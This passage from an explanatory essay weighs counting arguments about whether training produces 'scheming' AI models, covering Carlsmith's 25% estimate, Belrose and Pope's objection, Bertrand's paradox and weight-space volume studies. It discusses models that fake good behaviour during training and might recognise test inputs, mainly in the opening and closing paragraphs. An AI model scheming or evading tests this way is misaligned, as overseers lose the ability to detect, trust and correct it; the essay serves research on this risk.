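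Carlsmith doubts that this is a good approximation, because training may favour one class of models as a whole. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, a visitor who much prefers Mexican food will probably still eat Mexican. He also imagines $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every goal that is not schemer-like. If one step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps can offset this ratio, and a large training run has many more steps than that.

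He gives more weight to a "hazy" counting argument, which holds that because many different goals could lead to scheming, it deserves substantial probability unless there is good reason to think training avoids it. He calls this version unprincipled and informal. Overall, he estimated about a 25% chance of scheming for a model that is somewhat above human level, has coherent goals, understands its situation, and has learned long real-world tasks by standard methods.

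### How to divide the possibilities

Belrose and Pope put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less. They object that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize. Consider a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000 - 992}$$

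functions fit the examples perfectly. A function drawn at random from these would be right on about one new problem in 20,000. Trained networks do far better, so training does not pick at random among the functions that fit.

Networks can represent the bad functions, so limited expressiveness doesn't explain this. Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained "poisoned" networks that classify the training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data. These networks are in the low-loss set, often close to the ones that ordinary training finds.

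Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favor any. Its results depend on how one divides the outcomes. The probability of scheming is ½ if the outcomes are "the model schemes" and "it does not", but close to 1 if every possible long-term goal counts as a separate outcome.

The May 2026 post *counting arguments in ai safety* uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. In the paradox, an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and someone draws a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is ⅓ if they pick its two ends at random, ½ if they pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and ¼ if they pick the chord's midpoint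 at random within the circle. Each method spreads probability evenly over something different, and only knowledge of how the chord is actually drawn can decide between them.

Several readers defended counting. One replied to the May post that friendly goals would be a tiny minority under almost any reasonable division. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and used an example from biology to show that how rare something is among the possibilities does not determine how hard it is to select for. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction might produce one with legs, yet evolution has produced legs many times.

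Commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay instead replied that one should count programs or weight settings rather than functions. Suppose a computer runs programs that are exactly $n$ bits long, and a certain function needs only the first $k$ bits. The other $n-k$ bits can have any value, so $2^{n-k}$ programs compute that function. A function that needs ten fewer bits has 1,024 times as many programs. Simple functions therefore have the most programs, and a random program that fits the addition examples is much more likely to be one that adds. The parody about overfitting then fails, but a counting argument about goals may still hold.

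But the argument then depends on simplicity, and it is not obvious which side simplicity favours. One commenter argued that the simplest possible goal would almost certainly be one people do not want, and that a model with such a goal could still do well in training by scheming. Another thought that simpler goals should be favoured among those that fit the training, and asked what counting goals adds once some have more weight than others. Scheming may also need more computation than honest performance, because a schemer has to keep track of both the truth and its pretence.

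### Volume in weight space

For neural networks, the distribution of the initial weights can provide a definite way to count solutions. The volume of a set of weights is then the probability that a random draw from this distribution lands in it. The training program specifies the distribution, so Bertrand's paradox does not arise. Reordering the neurons produces copies of a solution, but these don't distort the comparison as long as every solution has the same number of distinct copies.

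One version of the volume hypothesis is that training tends to end in a kind of low-loss solution in proportion to that kind's volume. This is exactly true in the corridor model. If one draws $a$ and $b$ from the normal distribution and keeps only pairs that nearly fit the training data, the share of coin-followers is the same as after gradient flow. When the right end is easily visible, both procedures give about one in 80,000, whereas counting the two goals would give one in two. The shares match because gradient flow changes only the combination of weights that the data determine, and a normal distribution makes the remaining combination independent of it.

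Deep networks are harder to measure. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start at a trained network and move away from it in a random direction $u$ until its predictions differ from the original's by a KL divergence of 0.01. Let $r(u)$ be the distance at which this happens. For a network with $n$ weights and a uniform measure, the volume of the region is

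$$V = C_n\,\mathbb{E}_u\big[r(u)^n\big],$$

where $C_n$ is the volume of a ball of radius one in $n$ dimensions. The exponent makes the average extremely sensitive to the longest directions. With 31 million weights, a direction only 1% longer than another contributes about $10^{134{,}000}$ times as much. Random sampling almost always misses the longest directions, so Scherlis and Belrose sample flatter directions more often and correct for this. They also replace the uniform measure with the distribution of the initial weights, since some regions have infinite volume.

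For a language model with 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose estimate a probability of one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ that a random draw would land in the region. Probabilities this small are useful only for comparison. A poisoned image classifier ended training with a smaller volume than a normal one, as the volume hypothesis predicts, but it had a larger volume for much of training. Scherlis and Belrose do not know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. They also measure the region around one network, but finding the probability of a goal would require adding up the volumes of all the regions whose networks have that goal.

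Even exact volumes would help only if training selected solutions in proportion to them. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested this on small networks whose weights can only be 1 or −1. They used a random walk that estimates how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. From this they read off the test accuracy of a typical setting that makes no training errors, and compared it with the accuracy that gradient descent reaches. For their basic network, the results on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) were:

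| Training examples | Digits, typical setting | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, typical setting | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Volume alone therefore predicts worse networks than gradient descent finds, although the gap generally narrows with more data. In a deeper network trained on the digits, the gap widened again between 300 and 600 examples, from 8.3 to 12.6 percentage points. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training method matters most when data are scarce and the architecture matters more as data increase. Their networks are tiny next to a language model, and their weights can take only two values, unlike those of ordinary networks.

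An estimate of the risk of scheming based on volume could be too high if gradient descent produces honest models more often than their volume suggests, or too low if it produces them less often. Better test accuracy doesn't show which is the case, because a schemer also does well on test data that resemble its training data.

Nobody can yet carry out the calculation, because it requires a way to tell which weight settings produce a scheming model. Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume measurements may eventually help detect scheming, but their current method compares predictions on ordinary held-out data. A schemer could match an honest model on such data closely enough to fall within the same region. Telling the two apart would require inputs on which they act differently, and a model that understands its situation might recognize those inputs as a test.
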